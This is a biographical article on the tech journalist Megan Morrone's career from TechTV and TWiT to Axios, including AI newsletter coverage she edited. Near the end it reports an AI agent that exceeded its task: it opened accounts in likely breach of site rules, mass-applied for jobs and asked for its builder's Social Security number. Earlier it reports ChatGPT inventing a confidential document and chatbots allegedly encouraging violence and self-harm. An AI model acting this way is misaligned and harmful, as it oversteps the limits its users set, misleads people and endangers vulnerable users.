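# Megan Morrone: a career in technology journalism, from TechTV and TWiT to Axios

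## Broadcasting at TechTV and TWiT, to 2019

Megan Morrone is an American technology journalist who has worked in cable television, podcasting and online news. She joined Axios, a US news site, in September 2023 and is its technology editor. She also edits Axios AI+, its weekday newsletter on artificial intelligence. Before that, she spent about two decades explaining computers to people who do not work with them, much of it in broadcasting.

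### TechTV and The Screen Savers

TechTV was a US cable channel about computers and technology. It launched as ZDTV in 1998 and merged with G4, a video game channel, in 2004. The Screen Savers was its daily programme of technology news, demonstrations and live help for viewers. Leo Laporte, a radio and television presenter, created the show in 1998 and co-hosted it.

Morrone joined TechTV as a web producer. She had a degree in writing from Johns Hopkins University, and in the 1990s she had worked for two dot-com companies: LookSmart, which ran a directory of websites, and CitySearch, which published online city guides. Both appear in the notes to Techsploder's *Megan Morrone* (2024), a podcast interview by her former co-host Jason Howell. According to Peachpit's *Megan Morrone*, her author biography at the book publisher, she went in front of the camera "kicking and screaming" shortly after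 TechTV hired her. The biography lists her as then a regular contributor, a writer and a frequent host of The Screen Savers, and she also worked as a producer on the show. Viewers first knew her as Megan Olesky. She left in 2003.

One book from this period carries her name, *TechTV Leo Laporte's 2004 Technology Almanac* (Laporte and Morrone, 2003), which has a page for every day of 2004. A typical page had a short essay surrounded by tips, software recommendations and trivia. Topics included ergonomics, discount-travel websites and overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed). Each month had a theme. According to a reader's review on the bookseller ThriftBooks' page for the book, March was about staying safe online and October about email and spam. The entry for 3 January recommended four programs for diagnosing a computer's faults. The same reader thought that "heavy-duty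 geeks" would already know much of the material but average users would not. Those average users are roughly the audience Morrone went on writing for.

### Security advice at Microsoft

Morrone almost certainly joined Microsoft after TechTV, not before. The Org's *Megan Morrone*, a profile on a site that publishes company staff charts, puts Microsoft at the start of her career and includes TechTV in a closing list of other employers. But another reader reviewing the 2004 almanac on ThriftBooks, apparently while it was new, called her "formerly of TSS [The Screen Savers] and now of Microsoft". She also spent about 11 years writing and editing for Microsoft, which fits between her exit in 2003 and the full-time hosting job she took in January 2015. Those years do not fit before TechTV, since she spent at least part of the 1990s at LookSmart and CitySearch.

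Morrone worked for dot-com websites, then TechTV, then Microsoft. The Org's profile gives no dates for the Microsoft job and probably lists her employers out of order.

At Microsoft she edited and managed web pages on security and privacy. She developed and wrote material for the Microsoft Safety & Security Center, the company's advice site for ordinary users, and wrote for the blog Security Tips & Talk. She also wrote for one newsletter and managed the content of another. *Security Blogs and Twitter*, Microsoft's directory of its security publications, describes the blog's subject as tips on computer security and online safety. Most of the other publications listed there were for specialists, including one that reported on a conference about technical security issues and another that gave programmers guidance on writing safer software.

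Morrone was advising people on safe computer use on behalf of a firm that sold much of the software they used, so this was company writing rather than journalism. But it involved the same kind of explaining as the almanac's March pages, and she did it for longer than she held any of her broadcasting jobs.

### The first TWiT podcasts, 2006 to 2009

TWiT exists largely because TechTV collapsed. An archived encyclopedia entry, *Leo Laporte*, attributes Laporte's exit from the channel in 2004 to a dispute with Vulcan Ventures, an investment company, over stock ownership and the cancellation of Call for Help, which he hosted alongside The Screen Savers. His contract ended on 31 March, and viewers thought his absence from The Screen Savers the next day was an April Fool's joke. In 2005 he founded a podcast network and named it after its main show, This Week in Tech. The network covered technology,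 as TechTV had, and he eventually brought over many of the channel's people.

Morrone was one of them, at first as a sideline to her work at Microsoft. In late 2006 she guest co-hosted Inside the Net, a TWiT podcast about web services. The 12 September episode was about BookMooch, a site for swapping used books.

The following year she and Laporte started a programme called Jumping Monkeys, subtitled "Parenting in the Digital Age". The name came from a personal website that Morrone had kept since her TechTV days. She had three small children and Laporte had two teenagers, and the show drew openly on both families. The episode notes in TWiT's *Jumping Monkeys (Audio)* describe conversations of about an hour, nearly always with a guest. From late May 2008 most episodes also had a regular feature called "Spend, Save, Give", which suggested one thing to buy, one way to save money and one cause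 to support.

The show's guests covered a wide range of subjects, and technology was often only a small part of the discussion. Ashley Merryman explained why children lie, and the pediatrician Mike Patrick talked about vaccines. Another doctor, Danny Lee, discussed adolescent obesity and its connection with internet and video game use. Phoebe Ayers, a librarian, talked about a book she had co-written on how Wikipedia works. On 25 May 2008, Brad Stone, then a technology reporter at The New York Times, appeared as a parent of twins, as did Jennifer Granick, a civil liberties lawyer at the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

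The last episode went out on 15 November 2008. Its "spend" was Smart Girls and Smart Boys, a series of Nintendo DS games. Its "save" was a free online memory game to play instead of a bought one, and its "give" was advice on which old equipment schools can use. The show's end is sometimes dated to 2009 because Morrone waited until that February to announce that it would not return.

### Back at TWiT, 2015 to 2019

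In January 2015 TWiT announced that Morrone was joining as the new host of Tech News 2Night, an evening news show, from 12 January, and of iFive for the iPhone from 4 February. Both shows ended within about a year, but by then she was working on others. She had joined Laporte on iOS Today, a how-to show for owners of Apple's phones, tablets and watches, and in May the network had revived the programme on which the two had first worked together.

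According to the announcement reproduced in Jason's blog post *Leo Laporte returning with The New Screen Savers* (2015), the new show would run for an hour every Saturday from 2 May, with help segments, product news, surprises and occasional guest appearances by former hosts of the cable show. TWiT introduced Morrone as an original "Screen Saver". She began as one of several contributors who took turns beside Laporte, and a later TWiT show page, *The New Screen Savers*, lists her and Jason Howell as the regular co-hosts.

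Howell also became her main partner in news. When Mike Elgan, the host of the daily Tech News Today, left towards the end of 2015, Morrone anchored the programme alone for the rest of the year. According to TWiT's *Tech News Today in 2016* (2015), she and Howell took it over jointly on 4 January 2016. In October 2017 the network turned it into a weekly show, Tech News Weekly. The teaser advertised interviews with the journalists behind the week's main stories, and the episode notes list such guests. A February 2018 episode, listed in TWiT's *Tech News Weekly (MP3)*, had four guests, each on for about fifteen minutes. A Bloomberg reporter explained what happens to a person's bitcoin when they die, someone from the repair company iFixit showed a dismantled Apple speaker, an Ars Technica writer discussed looking for a way to watch the Olympics in high resolution, and a pediatrician spoke about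 children and screens. In another episode that winter, a reporter from Axios, Morrone's later employer, discussed the trade secrets trial between Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo.

By about 2018, she was hosting or co-hosting five TWiT shows, according to her biography on the podcast of Whole Life Challenge, a fitness programme. Besides the shows mentioned above, she worked on Know How, for people who build things at home, and Triangulation, a series of long interviews. The biography describes part of her job as "tips for normal people".

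### Notifications, phones and children

The trouble people have putting their devices down, a subject she kept returning to, best illustrates those tips. In her first year back, she and the podcaster Jonathan Strickland talked about distraction and multitasking in TWiT's *Are Notifications Ruining Your Life?* (2015), a clip from Tech News 2Night of 27 August. In TWiT's *Manoush Zomorodi* (2017), she interviewed Zomorodi, the host of Note to Self, a podcast on the personal side of technology, about privacy, politics and the importance of being bored.

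The summer of 2017 was Morrone's busiest stretch. In July she spoke with the psychotherapist Georgia Dow for TWiT's *Are You Addicted to Your Smartphone?* (2017). They discussed how to tell if you or your child has a problem, what to do about it, and how companies such as Snapchat design their apps to bring people back. On 10 August, in TWiT's *Tech Detox for Kids* (2017), she and Howell interviewed Michael Bishop, a retired psychologist who runs summer camps for young people who overuse screens. Two days later, Morrone began her own series on The New Screen Savers.

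She called the series Digital Cleanse, and TWiT billed it as ten lessons in how "to keep your tech from taking over your life". The first, in TWiT's *Robotic Safe Cracker* (2017), was about managing iPhone notifications. It was typical of her to approach a large problem through a small step. The discussion with Strickland two years earlier had dealt with distraction in general, while this lesson gave viewers one setting to change before the next. The approach also suited both the original and the new version of The Screen Savers, where people came for help with a particular device.

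In January 2017, Morrone and Howell swapped phones for a month, which TWiT (2017) announced as "The Great American TWiT Switch". Morrone, who hosted the iPhone show, had to learn Android, while Howell, who hosted the Android show, learned the iPhone. They asked the audience to send tips as they went.

The claims about addiction are open to question. TWiT's summary of the July conversation says research shows that smartphone use affects teenage brains, but it cites no study, and not everyone accepts the word "addiction". In April 2019 the cognitive scientist Celia Hodent discussed the problem with the term "gaming addiction" in an interview with a different TWiT host, listed in TWiT's *Triangulation (Audio)*. Not all of Morrone's guests on children and screens were promoting a remedy. The pediatrician on that February 2018 news show was Jenny Radesky, lead author of the American Academy of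 Pediatrics' guidelines on media and young children. In TWiT's *Kids and Screen Time* (2018) she spoke as one of about 100 experts who had signed a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw Messenger Kids, Facebook's messaging app for children. Morrone and Howell had already raised concerns about the app in December.

Other podcasters came to associate her with the subject. Daily Tech News Show's *DTNTS 2819* (2016) had her on to discuss how parents who love technology should handle children who love it too.

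### Artificial intelligence on the programmes

These shows treated artificial intelligence as one topic among many, and at first mostly as a marketing term. On 26 April 2017 Morrone and Howell interviewed Alex Kantrowitz, a BuzzFeed reporter, for a Tech News Today segment that became TWiT's *AI Winter is Coming* (2017). An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest dry up because the technology has disappointed people, as happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Kantrowitz complained that every company now claimed to have AI, including Starbucks, Mastercard and Amazon, whose Echo Look, a camera for the bedroom, used it to give fashion advice. Asked whether the technology lived up to the hype, he said it probably did not. That was a reasonable comment on the advertising of 2017, but no AI winter followed.

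At its developer conference in May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephones a business and books an appointment in a voice that people can take for human. Morrone hosted the segment in TWiT's *What You Need to Know About Google I/O* (2018), and Howell called in from the conference to talk about how creepy Duplex was. Howell also reported on Google's new tools for helping people limit their phone use, the kind of subject Digital Cleanse covered. Tech News Weekly returned to Duplex in June with *Talking to Google Duplex* (2018), in which the Gizmodo writer Sam Rutherford, who had spoken to the system, described how he broke it. TWiT wrote in its note to the segment that Google's demonstration had raised more questions than it answered about the ethics of AI development.

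Morrone's fullest treatment of AI at TWiT was a Triangulation interview on 1 February 2019 with Meredith Broussard, a software developer and data journalist (TWiT, *Meredith Broussard*, 2019). Broussard had written *Artificial Unintelligence*, in which she argues against the idea that technology can solve all our problems. They discussed self-driving cars, the digital divide between people with and without good access to technology, and the difference between AI, the broad field, and machine learning, the branch of it in which software picks up patterns from data.

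In *Triangulation 383 Meredith Broussard*, Chris Aldrich (2019) noted what he remembered as a listener. The conversation opened with memories of the internet in the 1990s. Broussard then explained her term "technochauvinism", which Aldrich had first taken to mean something like the attitude of a "tech bro". She defined it as the belief that technology is always the solution to every problem. As an example, she described looking into her local schools and finding them short of books as well as computers, and the two speakers discussed how some of those shortages might be fixed.

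Morrone was interviewing Broussard, whose thesis was that more technology is sometimes the wrong answer. Morrone probably needed little persuading, as she had spent a summer teaching viewers to switch off their notifications.

Morrone hosted six more Triangulation interviews that spring. In March Kashmir Hill, an investigative reporter at Gizmodo, described her six-week attempt to stop Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple from making any money from her. In April Leander Kahney discussed his biography of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, including the company's clash with the FBI over iPhone encryption. Morrone discussed how science fiction differs from futurism with the novelists Charlie Jane Anders and Cory Doctorow in separate interviews. The last interview, on 14 June, was with Julian Guthrie, the author of a book about four women who made their careers in Silicon Valley's male-dominated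 investment business.

In the interview of 24 May, Morrone and Jessica Powell, once Google's head of communications, discussed how Powell's satirical novel about Silicon Valley became the first print book from Medium, an online publishing platform. On 28 June 2019 Morrone wrote on Twitter that that day had been her last at TWiT, and she next went to work for Medium.

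## Editing at Medium, Protocol and Morning Brew, 2019 to 2023

Morrone left TWiT for Medium in the summer of 2019, moving from on-air work to editing. Because editors' work is less visible than presenters', most of the evidence about her next few years concerns the publications she ran. Her own reporting reappears in the record in mid-2023, some of it about AI.

### Debugger at Medium

Anyone can publish on Medium, but at that time the company also ran its own magazines. Morrone was a senior editor at one of them, OneZero, which covered the impact of technology on people. She later worked at IT Brew, a newsletter for people who manage companies' computer systems, and her contributor page there lists her job title at OneZero.

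In October 2020 OneZero gained two offshoots: Future Human, on science, and Debugger, on "how we use gadgets, apps, and services". In a front-page letter announcing them, the editor complained that websites funded by advertising all chase the same news, and compared the internet to an ice-cream parlour with "31 takes on vanilla".

Morrone was responsible for everything on Debugger, according to Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists' job changes. The Org lists her title at Medium as senior editor for technology. Debugger opened more than a year after she left TWiT, so she presumably worked on OneZero first.

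The new arrangement gave Debugger the subjects closest to Morrone's TWiT shows, consumer products and how to use them. OneZero kept surveillance, automation and the moderation of online platforms. Its front page that month carried an item on software that watches students through their webcams during exams. Students had told The New York Times they were afraid of being penalised for a disorder, for looking after siblings or for having darker skin. On the same page, Alex Kantrowitz, Morrone's guest in 2017 on the hype about AI, interviewed Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and the star of the documentary The Social Dilemma. It is unclear whether Morrone edited any of this coverage of automated systems.

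It is also unclear how Debugger ended. Morrone, who ran it, left for Protocol in June 2021, about eight months after the launch.

### Protocol Workplace

Protocol was a news site about the technology industry, aimed largely at people who worked in it. Robert Allbritton, who then owned the political news organisation Politico, started it in early 2020. He hoped to repeat Politico's success with a new subject, according to Darcy's CNN report of November 2022, *Protocol, the tech-news focused website, will shutter*. Before the launch, managing editor Joanna Pearlstein promised journalism "essential to tech insiders", according to Robinson's guide for freelance writers on the media jobs site Mediabistro. Koala's *Protocol*, a listing on a business data site, describes the intended readers as senior decision-makers in technology, business and public policy. It says Protocol's subjects included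 the big technology companies of the US and China, financial technology and the "evolving tech workplace".

Many of Protocol's readers worked for companies that made phones. This was a new audience for Morrone, who at TWiT had helped people having trouble using their phones.

As a senior editor, Morrone launched Workplace, a section with its own staff that covered remote work, diversity, labour and management. Talking Biz News named the staff shortly before it opened. Amber Burton, a personal finance reporter at The Wall Street Journal, would cover technology related to work. Allison Levitsky came from the Silicon Valley Business Journal, where she had written about diversity and the workforce. Sarah Roach, a recent graduate who had edited her university's student newspaper, joined as a reporter and producer. Becca Evans was the copy editor, and Elizabeth Corcoran, who had co-founded the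 education news site EdSurge, was a columnist.

Within months, Protocol also hired Lizzy Lawrence, then an intern at The Baltimore Sun, to cover workplace tools and productivity software from September, according to Roush (2021) in *Protocol hires Lawrence as a reporter*. Her hiring brought the team to four reporters. Morrone managed six, according to The Org's profile, so the team probably kept growing.

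Two of those jobs, Burton's and Lawrence's, covered the technology people use at work, which would have included software that assigns, measures or monitors work. But the staff announcements do not mention AI, and it would be an exaggeration to call Workplace an AI section.

### The closure of Protocol

Protocol had launched a few weeks before the pandemic shutdowns of 2020 and soon laid off 13 people, about a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022). In 2021, the year Morrone arrived, the German publisher Axel Springer bought both Protocol and Politico. Early in 2022 Protocol still seemed to be expanding, and its president told Axios that it planned to add 25 positions to support new products, such as newsletters on climate and technology policy.

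On Tuesday 15 November 2022, managers told the staff at a meeting that the website would stop publishing that Thursday. Every newsletter except the main one, Source Code, ended the same day. The staff of around 60 would remain employees until 16 December and then qualify for eight weeks' severance pay.

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, wrote to staff that the company had considered keeping Protocol separate or moving it into another Axel Springer brand. She did not think Protocol made sense as a business on its own. Darcy's unnamed sources gave a more specific reason. They said Protocol would fall well short of its 2022 revenue target and that 2023 looked no better. Protocol sold much of its advertising to companies in the industry it covered, so it had little protection when they had a bad year and cut their spending.

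Politico said it would strengthen its own technology coverage, and some of Protocol's staff had a chance to get jobs there. Morrone did not stay on, according to her profile on The Org, which lists her as leaving Protocol that November and next working at Morning Brew. She had been at Protocol for about 17 months.

### Contract work at Morning Brew

Morning Brew publishes business newsletters, several of them for particular professions. Morrone worked there on contract, as interim editor at HR Brew, a newsletter for people who work in human resources, and as a reporter at IT Brew.

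HR Brew was the natural successor to Workplace. It comes out every weekday and covers recruiting, managing people and complying with employment rules. The Muse's *Editor, HR Brew (Contract)* (2025), an advertisement for a later temporary editor, describes the work as assigning, approving and editing stories and writing their headlines. The editor also had to maintain the company's "engaging, informative, clever" style. Morrone's contract, two years earlier, may have differed in its details.

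She also freelanced. In 2023 she was a contributor to the business magazine Fast Company and to the podcast Daily Tech News Show, where she had been a guest in 2016. A short biography at the online magazine proto.life also lists BBC Worklife among the outlets she had written for. It describes her as a tech editor at Axios, so it dates from after September 2023, and anything she wrote for proto.life may also be from that later period.

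### Reporting on generative AI, summer 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Protocol's staff learned they were losing their jobs. The chatbot led almost every business publication to cover generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. By the following summer, Morrone was covering generative AI for IT Brew.

Her contributor page there lists ten stories, three of them about generative AI. The others cover everyday corporate computing, such as the cost of cloud services (computing power and storage rented over the internet) and why Ticketmaster's trouble with Taylor Swift tickets was hard to fix. One, which would have suited Workplace, reports that women were losing more technology jobs than men and that experts disagreed about why. Another is about lazy passwords, which she must have known well from years of writing safety advice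 at Microsoft.

The earliest of the three is an interview, IT Brew's *AWS’ Ben Schreiner talks cloud costs, data overload, and Gen AI* (2023), published on 25 July. Schreiner was head of business innovation for small and medium-sized companies at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Morrone asked him about his customers' biggest misconceptions about generative AI. "That it's magic," he answered. "It's not magic. It's math."

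Schreiner argued that companies were starting in the wrong place and should first choose a problem to solve and get their data in order, because a model working from bad data gives bad answers. He cited an Amazon survey in which 90% of respondents said they were modernising how they managed data but only 42% were using it to drive growth. He saw the other 58% as an opportunity. They were also potential customers for his employer, which sells the storage and software they would need.

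He also claimed that generative AI was nothing new at Amazon, citing the voice assistant Alexa, various chatbots and Polly, which turns text into speech. This is generous to Amazon, because Polly generates audio only by reading supplied text aloud, and people were excited about AI that could write. Morrone did not challenge the claim. Still, her question was useful for readers whose bosses had just discovered ChatGPT, and it resembles the one she and Howell had asked Kantrowitz.

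The second story, IT Brew's *Everyone's cheating on coding tests. Can a chatbot help?* (2023), appeared on 9 August. It covered CodeSignal, which tests applicants for programming jobs and whose clients included Meta, Instacart and Zoom. That day the company announced Cosmo, a chatbot meant to help employers find candidates, partly by detecting who had used generative AI to cheat.

CodeSignal's founder, Tigran Sloyan, said that 7–9% of applicants had cheated before the generative AI boom and that the share had since risen to 20–30%. He thought most tools for detecting AI-written work were useless because they examine only the finished answer, and AI can produce one almost indistinguishable from a person's. CodeSignal has applicants type their code into its software, which Sloyan said could detect whether they were thinking a problem through or pasting in a solution from ChatGPT.

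The method is plausible, but the evidence in the article is weak. Both percentages come from CodeSignal, which was launching an anti-cheating product, and the article does not explain how the company identified cheaters. If its detection had improved, some of the increase would be cheating it used to miss. No one outside the company tested whether the software could catch an applicant who copied an answer by hand from a second screen.

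The more lasting part of the story is about employers. Programmers were already using ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in their daily work. Morrone pointed out that companies did not necessarily want applicants to use these tools in a test, and some did not want employees using them at all. Sloyan expected banks and other heavily regulated businesses to need years to resolve the legal questions. He also argued that a university education in one's twenties was no longer enough for a whole career. Recruiters had sought him out because of his MIT degree, which he thought was a poor way to hire people.

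The third story, IT Brew's *For this security company, AI hallucinations are a feature, not a bug* (28 August 2023), is about Jericho Security, which used generative AI to write fake phishing emails. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or access, and companies send their staff harmless imitations to train them. The headline is a joke about a firm that makes things up on purpose. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, and the article does not discuss hallucinations.

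Jericho's chief executive, Sage Wohns, told IT Brew that criminals were already using ChatGPT and similar tools to write messages that could fool almost anyone, including him. He proposed showing people AI-written scams often so that they would get better at spotting them. Morrone called this a "theory", and neither she nor Wohns offered any results from the training. She also cited the security firm Darktrace, which had reported that April a 135% rise in phishing attempts that were better written and used more elaborate tricks. That rise is consistent with criminals using chatbots but does not prove it, and Darktrace also sells protection against such attacks.

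Morrone then assessed the product under two headings, "Is it private?" and "Is it nice?" On privacy, Wohns said that Jericho ran its own privately hosted model on top of OpenAI's GPT-4 and did not let outside models train on its clients' data. But the company also trained its system on data bought from brokers on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen information, and this data included leaked passwords. Wohns said most of the data came from social media and other websites, and that Jericho avoided private information it would consider "a bridge too far". Jericho set that limit itself, and Morrone did not pursue the point further. The company had used phone numbers collected from the web in early tests on its own staff, but dropped them from the final version.

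The second question was how such tests treat employees. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy had sent its staff a test email promising a $650 bonus that did not exist, with a deadline for clicking the link. Wohns called that "mean-spirited and not educational". The example is a good one because the harm came from the message and had nothing to do with AI. A tool that writes more convincing messages would make such mistakes easier to repeat.

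Each of the three articles relies on an interview with someone who had something to sell, which is common in short trade reporting. Morrone treats AI in them as a practical matter of hiring, security and company data. She was already covering AI regularly before she joined Axios, though only a few weeks of that coverage can be documented.

### The hiring announcement

Talking Biz News reported Morrone's next job on 7 September 2023, ten days after the phishing story. *Axios hires Morrone as tech editor* (Roush, 2023) said that she would start the following week. According to the notice, she had been working at Morning Brew on contract, had edited Protocol Workplace, and had been responsible for all of Debugger's content at Medium. It described her as "a podcast producer and host" without naming TWiT or TechTV, and mentioned Microsoft and her degree from Johns Hopkins but not AI.

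## Axios and the turn to AI, 2023 to 2026

Morrone worked at Axios from September 2023 to September 2026, and AI became the main part of her job. As technology editor, she managed the technology team, led AI coverage and edited the daily AI newsletter, according to *CNBC hires Morrone from Axios as tech editor* (Roush, 2026). She also reported stories herself, but others wrote much of the AI coverage she worked on.

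### How Axios AI+ works

Axios AI+ replaced an older technology newsletter, Axios Login, in July 2023, about two months before Morrone arrived. In the last issue of *Axios Login*, Ina Fried invited readers to follow her and her colleague Ryan Heath to "the Next Big Thing". Fried is Axios's chief technology correspondent and the author of AI+, according to her Axios staff page, *Ina Fried*.

An issue usually takes four or five minutes to read. Axios writes in short blocks with labels such as "Why it matters", "Yes, but" and "The bottom line", a style it calls Smart Brevity. The main items come first, followed by "Training data", a list of links to other news, and "+ This", which is often a joke. It ends with thanks to the editor and the copy editor.

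The issue Axios (2026) sent on 29 April is typical. It ran to 1,095 words and opened with a notice for Axios's AI conference in New York. In a short report that followed, Maria Curi and Ashley Gold wrote that the White House was preparing guidance that would let federal agencies use new models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, although the US government had designated the company a supply chain risk. The models included Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful.

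The lead item was about Biohub, a research nonprofit headed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Biohub had told Axios early that it was committing $500 million over five years to AI simulations of the human body, with $400 million for its own work and $100 million for other groups. Biohub's chief, Alex Rives, said most existing datasets cover about a billion cells and he hoped for at least ten times as many. He also said nobody yet knew how much the extra data would improve the predictions.

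The second item reported that investors in private AI companies were unworried by news that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. One unnamed investor, who owned stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was optimistic that the companies would cover the high cost of computing by raising prices. But the item also reported signs that venture investors were growing more sceptical of OpenAI in particular.

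Two shorter items followed. Elon Musk had testified in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and OpenAI's models were about to go on sale through Amazon's cloud. The closing oddities included South Africa's draft AI policy, which the government had withdrawn because it contained what looked like AI hallucinations.

The sign-up notice below the issue lists four reporters: Fried, Madison Mills, Gold and Curi. Gold and Curi cover technology policy. Mills, who has a background in finance, had become Fried's co-author that February. It is reasonable to guess that she wrote the investor story, but the main items are unsigned. The issue closes with thanks to Morrone for editing it and Matt Piper for copy editing it. Morrone's editing credit does not show that she wrote any of the items or holds the opinions in them.

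Morrone shared the editing credit on several issues in 2024 and 2025 with Scott Rosenberg, the managing editor of technology according to Axios' *Scott Rosenberg*. Rosenberg alone edited the issue of 21 July 2025, which led with the risks of chatbots for very young children (Axios, 2025). Mackenzie Weinger edited the issue of 9 February 2026, which introduced Mills (Axios, 2026). By spring 2026, Morrone was regularly the sole editor.

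She seems to have presented the newsletter at times as well. On 3 July, Rosenberg (2025) told *Axios AI+* readers that "Megan is taking a few days off too" and that he was their only guide that day. The two had probably been filling in for Fried.

Axios has a business relationship with OpenAI, one of the companies that AI+ covers most. OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive, and in return helps pay for Axios's expansion into new cities and supplies some AI tools. Axios says it has editorial independence. On 9 September 2026, Axios (2026) printed this disclosure under an item on The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. Two other items about OpenAI in the same issue, including an exclusive on its new image editor, did not carry the disclosure.

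### Sora, chatbots and children

OpenAI released Sora, which makes video from a written description, to ChatGPT's paying users on 9 December 2024. Morrone and Rosenberg edited the next day's issue, which led with an unsigned item on the release. Axios (2024) described it as a large-scale experiment in making and watching realistic fake video, and noted that OpenAI presented it in much the same way.

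Sora's videos lasted up to 20 seconds. Marques Brownlee, who reviews gadgets online and had used it before the release, found that it often got basic physics wrong. Objects appeared and vanished, especially when something passed in front of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to block illegal uses without limiting "creative expression", and the company restricted uploads of pictures of people. Sora was not available in Europe or the UK, and Axios' *With OpenAI's Sora, the AI video flood is here* (2024) suggested that EU privacy law might be the reason.

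Sora lasted about sixteen months. OpenAI later noted in its launch announcement, *Sora is here* (2024), that the product had been unavailable since 26 April 2026. AI video did not depend on Sora, since Google was already supplying a rival to business customers when Sora launched, and Meta was developing another.

The second item that day was closer to Morrone's old subjects. Embodied, which made a $799 talking robot for children aged five to ten, was closing after an investor pulled out. The robot, Moxie, needed a constant connection to an AI system on the company's servers, so every Moxie would stop working, probably within days. Parents would get no refund and would have to explain to their children what had happened.

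Two days later Axios (2024) devoted both main items to Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented characters. Parents in Texas had sued the company that week. Their suit included a screenshot in which a character encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. A mother in Florida had already sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, said people spent "many, many hours a day" on such apps. Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, replied that the average was nowhere near that, but the item gives no figure from him. Hansen objected mainly to the imbalance of power between a company full of clever people trying to hold a user's attention and "the mind of one person". Morrone had discussed a similar problem with Snapchat in 2017. This time the coverage was more careful about addiction, noting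 that child safety advocates had made similar claims about music, video games and social media for years, with few long-term studies to support them.

Chatbots and mental health had become a regular subject of the newsletter by 2 September 2025, when Axios (2025) led with a proposal that AI companies stop making their products seem human. Supporters included Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Axios argued that a first-person voice and a friendly persona are design choices, since Google search had answered questions for decades without either. The main difficulty is that many customers like the persona. When GPT-5 made ChatGPT slightly less personal, users protested so loudly that OpenAI brought back the older model for paying users. Rosenberg and Morrone edited that issue too.

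Morrone was sole editor on 9 March 2026, when the lead story was about the courts. A father had sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google said Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline multiple times. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios (2026) that such cases could lead to rules requiring companies to test models for specific harms before release. He conceded that this testing would be narrower than the safety testing some people want. Later that month, just after its Washington summit, Axios linked to a verdict ordering Meta and YouTube to pay $3 million to a woman who blamed them for her social media addiction.

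The most detailed safety test in these issues appeared on 12 May. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had tested six major models with 300 role-played conversations about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the conversations, which ran 10 to 15 turns each. Mpathic ran a separate test on eating disorders. The models mostly handled open talk of suicide well. They did worse when someone described an eating disorder as dieting or discipline, partly because they tend to agree with the user. Axios (2026) warned readers that AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models. Morrone had commented less on similar commercial interests in her 2023 stories for IT Brew.

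The same issue also covered people who choose AI companions. Sara Megan Kay, who has a virtual husband on the app Replika, said of people like herself, "We're lonely, not stupid." In a survey of people in the US and UK, nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% reported an emotional attachment, even in the age group most likely to feel one, which suggests that much of this use is casual.

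In June the newsletter turned to government control of the models themselves. The White House had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's wide release, after an earlier directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. On 29 June Axios (2026) concluded that access to the best models was too valuable to leave to "opaque government discretion", a stronger opinion than AI+ usually gives. Morrone edited the issue, but Fried introduced it, and the conclusion isn't evidence of Morrone's own view.

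### Her own advice on chatbots

Her own views are clearest in the issue of *Axios Finish Line*, the company's evening newsletter, that she hosted on 24 February 2026. Morrone (2026) wrote, "If you're still using your chatbot like it's Google, stop." She told readers to think of themselves as a coach and the AI as the best player on the team, and to check its work.

The occasion was a report that Anthropic had published that day on how skilfully people use Claude. In only 30% of conversations did users tell it how they would like it to interact with them. The report also found that the more polished an answer looked, the less people questioned it. Morrone turned the findings into three pieces of advice:

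- Treat the first answer as a draft and keep pushing back.
- Be suspicious of answers that look finished. Put the same question to several chatbots, or ask one to check its own facts and show its sources.
- Tell the chatbot in advance to flag uncertainty or to challenge your assumptions, and save those instructions in its settings.

This resembles the "tips for normal people" part of her TWiT job, and the third tip could have been a Digital Cleanse lesson. She concluded that when a chatbot disappoints, "It's not always them; it's you." That message was also convenient for Anthropic, whose report supplied the advice. The 30% figure measures how often people give such instructions, not how much their answers improve.

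The weakest suggestion is asking a chatbot to check itself. In the July 2025 issue that Rosenberg introduced, an Axios reporter described asking ChatGPT for background on the finance company Wealthfront. ChatGPT cited figures from a confidential investor presentation that it had apparently made up. Asked about the document, it gave a page count of about 35, the names of two banks and a story about a non-disclosure agreement. It withdrew all this only after the reporter asked how it could have received a confidential file. Asking a chatbot for sources helps if the reader opens them.

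### The agent that applied for 278 jobs

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software or websites itself. It can use the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it can also send an email, fill in a form or delete a file. According to an AI+ issue that Morrone edited on 25 June (Axios, 2026), ordinary people began letting agents control their browsers and manage their calendars in early 2026. The item's unnamed author, a journalist who had covered cybersecurity for years, used agents to file expense reports and make hair appointments.

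Morrone's story about one of these agents led AI+ on 4 March 2026. The newsletter printed it without her name, but the following Monday's issue credited her. She interviewed Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, a company that connects AI systems to other software. He had used OpenClaw, a free framework that had recently become popular, to build an agent he named Octavius Fabrius.

Botero suggested that the agent try to get a government job. It needed to buy a web domain for this, so he gave it a virtual credit card with a small budget and asked it to pay him back. The agent then began looking for any paid work. It opened an email account, a LinkedIn profile and a page on the programming site GitHub, which Botero was "pretty sure" broke those companies' rules. Axios (2026) reported that in one week the agent applied for 278 jobs on LinkedIn and Craigslist, and to two start-up programmes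 and two programming contests. It also tried to register a company and asked Botero for his Social Security number, which he refused to provide.

One employer, a seller of menopause supplements, gave the agent a trial copywriting assignment and then turned it down because the writing was "too AI obvious".

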